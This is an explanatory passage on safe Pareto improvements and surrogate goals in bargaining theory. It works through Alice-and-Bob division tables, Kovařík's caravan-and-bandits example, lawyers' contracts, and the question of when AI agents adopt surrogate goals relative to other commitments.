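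The difference is between what the others do and what the player expects them to do. Here are three ways Alice could behave:

| Demand if Bob takes part | Demand if Bob unexpectedly refuses | Demand if she knows beforehand that he will refuse | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 50 | No | No |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

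In the first row, Bob does best by refusing the SPI, which gets him 50 instead of 37.5. The second row is DiGiovanni's example of a player who meets one condition and violates the other. Bob can't lower Alice's demand by refusing, so he takes part, but he would have been better off if she had never counted on him to take part.

The argument for participation independence is that it ensures a player who joins an SPI is in no worse a bargaining position than if they had refused. The renegotiation programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* meet this condition automatically because the players choose their programs independently, so Bob's actual choice can't affect Alice's. Her beliefs about his choice can still affect hers, so the paper's result that self-interested players will renegotiate is compatible with everyone demanding more than they would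 without renegotiation.

DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it prevents the outcome in which Bob refuses the SPI and both players lose. If an AI developer's system makes the same demands as it would without SPIs, it at least doesn't make conflict more likely with systems that won't use SPIs.

The division example also suggests that participation independence can be too weak to make Bob join. If he can announce his refusal before Alice sets her demand, the Alice in the second row will ask for only 50, and Bob gains 12.5 by refusing. DiGiovanni describes both definitions as provisional and leaves open whether SPIs need the stronger one.

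### Kovařík's caravan

Vojtěch Kovařík had already raised a similar objection, which DiGiovanni cites as a precursor of foreknowledge independence. Kovařík argues that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise acts as though SPIs didn't exist. Ideally, a fairy would appear without warning after all the representatives had set off and offer to replace the worst outcomes with better ones. In reality, people will know about SPIs when they choose their representatives.

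In Kovařík's example, a caravan meets bandits on the road. If the bandits attack with weapons and the caravan gives in, some of the goods get trampled and the two sides split the rest. If the caravan resists, everything is lost and both sides suffer injuries. Under the proposed SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. The first payoff in each cell is the caravan's.

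| Caravan's policy | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed, whatever the caravan's policy is. By default, the caravan gives in to armed bandits and each side gets 3. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits will tell the caravan to resist, because resisting gets the merchant 9 and giving in gets only 4. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed, because they get −1 from a fight if they are unarmed and −2 if they are armed. The only equilibrium gives the bandits −1, which is 4 less than they get without the SPI.

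The merchant in this equilibrium behaves like Alice in the second row of the earlier table. The caravan resists whether or not these particular bandits have weapons, so the policy meets participation independence. It violates foreknowledge independence, because a merchant who knew the bandits would be armed would have told the caravan to give in.

If the bandits can earn 1 by farming, they will give up robbery, which may be a good result. Kovařík then replaces them with rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and also live on a share of the goods. If the rangers leave, the merchant would lose 1 by traveling, so he stays at home. The merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1 from farming, whereas each side got 3 before. The possibility of an SPI leaves both sides worse off here.

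The result depends on how the players meet:

- If the bandits can commit openly before the merchant decides, they do best by refusing the SPI. The merchant then tells the caravan to give in, and the bandits keep their 3.
- If the same merchant and bandits meet over and over, the merchant may have a reason to give in to unarmed demands, because the bandits can go back to using weapons. This can sustain an equilibrium in which each side gets 4.
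- If there are many merchants and bandits, policies can change without anyone intending it. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, caravans that resist earn more than caravans that give in. Tougher caravans then become more common even if merchants first sent them by chance.

Oesterheld accepts that SPIs need something like Kovařík's condition, but thinks players can often meet it. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, he agrees that there would be a problem if someone planned to give an AI agent a surrogate goal in 20 years and let that plan change many of their decisions in the meantime. The problem is smaller if an agent adopts the goal immediately and uses it in all later decisions, or if the SPI covers a single isolated dispute.

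His example of an isolated dispute is a settlement between lawyers. The two parties sign a contract to pay their lawyers according to the payoffs of the instructed game. In the division example, Alice would pay her lawyer as if a refusal brought her 0 instead of 30. Demanding 60 is then worth 45 on average to the lawyer, and demanding 50 is worth 50. So the lawyer demands 50, despite knowing that failure is harmless.

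Alice could still get around the contract by hiring a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, but Kovařík suspects they are better at this than they realize. Kovařík thinks the arrangement is most likely to work in one-off disputes, where clients have had less time to favor aggressive lawyers.

The merchant could also make the stronger commitment to work out the best policy for a world in which all bandits carry weapons, and to follow it whether or not they do. Kovařík agrees that this would solve the problem but doesn't see how a person could commit to it, because a world without SPIs might differ in too many other ways. Such a commitment may be more realistic for advanced AI systems.

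Kovařík's examples show that introducing SPIs can make someone worse off. This doesn't refute the theorems, which compare outcomes under fixed policies. Their guarantee therefore applies when players chose their policies before they could count on an SPI, or when something like the lawyers' contract keeps those policies unchanged.

Kovařík describes two further limits on SPIs. When players meet repeatedly and don't know each other's payoffs, a player might refuse an SPI that would help them, hoping the other side will offer a more favorable one next time. An SPI also protects only the players, so companies could use one to avoid a price war that would have benefited their customers.

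### Why compare an SPI only with the default?

Even if nobody changes their demands, a player might have a better option than either the default or the SPI. Oesterheld raises this problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As DiGiovanni restates it, Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee compares the new instructions only with the original game, not with a third set of instructions that might be better still for one player.

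In the threat from the previous section, Alice may spend $100 on negative ads unless Bob leaves the market. If a surrogate goal leads her to burn money rather than run the ads, the threat costs Bob $120 on average. Suppose Bob could instead make his agent refuse every threat. If Alice learned this in time, a threat would only cost her money, so she wouldn't make one, and Bob would lose nothing. If she ran the ads anyway, he would lose $500. Refusing every threat is therefore better for Bob than the surrogate goal if he thinks the chance of her running the ads is below 24%.

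Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the surrogate goal. It doesn't harm Alice, whereas refusal takes away the $60 she would have gained on average. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong his bargaining position is, which he would need to do to estimate that 24%. These reasons matter if Bob fears retaliation or distrusts his estimates. If he is purely self-interested and confident that Alice will back down, he has no reason to choose the surrogate goal over refusal.

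Another answer is to find an SPI that improves every program a player might choose, as attempted in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Bob can then apply the SPI to a policy of refusing all threats, so he doesn't have to choose between the two. If Alice has already committed to carrying out some threat, she burns $100 instead of running the ads, and Bob's loss falls from $500 to nothing.

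This closes the gap for any program Bob has already chosen. But the SPI also makes refusal more attractive to Bob, because a failed threat no longer hurts him. If that leads him to choose a different program, Alice may be worse off than she would be without SPIs, so the moral hazard returns.

Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into stages, which he calls decision factorization. Bob first decides only whether to adopt a surrogate goal and leaves all other commitments for later. At this first stage, he can reason that he would rather have Alice burn money than run ads, whatever policy toward threats he later adopts. He doesn't yet have to compare the surrogate goal with a policy of refusal, because he can still choose refusal at the second stage.

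Because of this gap, an SPI may not be a player's best choice, even though it is still safe relative to the default. Splitting the decision helps only if the player can postpone the other commitments, so the order in which players commit matters.

### Which commitment comes first

In the threat example, suppose Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal but decides himself how it will respond to threats. He tells the agent to refuse, because he knows that a refused threat will no longer harm him, while giving in costs him $300. If the agent instead adopts the surrogate goal first and then makes the decision itself, burning $100 is as bad to it as the $500 harm from the ads, so it has the same reason to give in as Bob had before.

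For this reason, DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, particularly if foreknowledge independence is necessary. An agent that already has the goal can lose from the threats its demands may provoke, unlike someone who sets the demands before the goal is adopted.

The order might also make SPIs easier to verify. Renegotiation requires each side to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. If an AI agent had a surrogate goal and full control over the bargaining, the other side might only have to confirm that the agent's goals had changed. DiGiovanni lists this as a question for research. Confirming the change wouldn't show whether the agent's owner had picked an unusually aggressive agent before giving it the surrogate goal.

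Commitments can also conflict before an SPI is in place. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and learn too late that the demands are incompatible. Each could try to avoid this by promising to back down if it discovers such a conflict, but if one system is known to back down to 40%, the other gains by committing to 60%. Both may foresee this and prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

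An SPI could leave both demands at 60% and change only what happens when they clash. If a clash gives each side 30 out of 100 instead of nothing, a system facing a firm demand for 60% still gets more by accepting 40, so the change doesn't reward it for holding out. But the successors can use such an SPI only if their instructions allow it. An order to demand 60% and fight over any refusal, with no exceptions, would rule it out.

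The SPI also can't make up for demands that it caused. If both sides demanded 60% only because they expected a clash to be harmless, each gets 30 instead of the 50 they would have gotten from an equal split.

Rules that developers write for other reasons can have the same effect as a rigid commitment, as with the ban on value changes without human approval described earlier. Such rules can make an SPI unavailable when the players need it, but that isn't evidence that the SPI would be unsafe. Besides an exception to the rule, DiGiovanni suggests another low-effort remedy, which is to put good material about SPIs in a model's training data.

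DiGiovanni also hopes to compile a checklist of warning signs that people and AI systems could consult before making commitments. He acknowledges that it may not help much if most of the danger comes from a race to commit first. In such a race, each side has a reason to act before working through a checklist, because waiting could leave it facing a demand that the other side can no longer withdraw.
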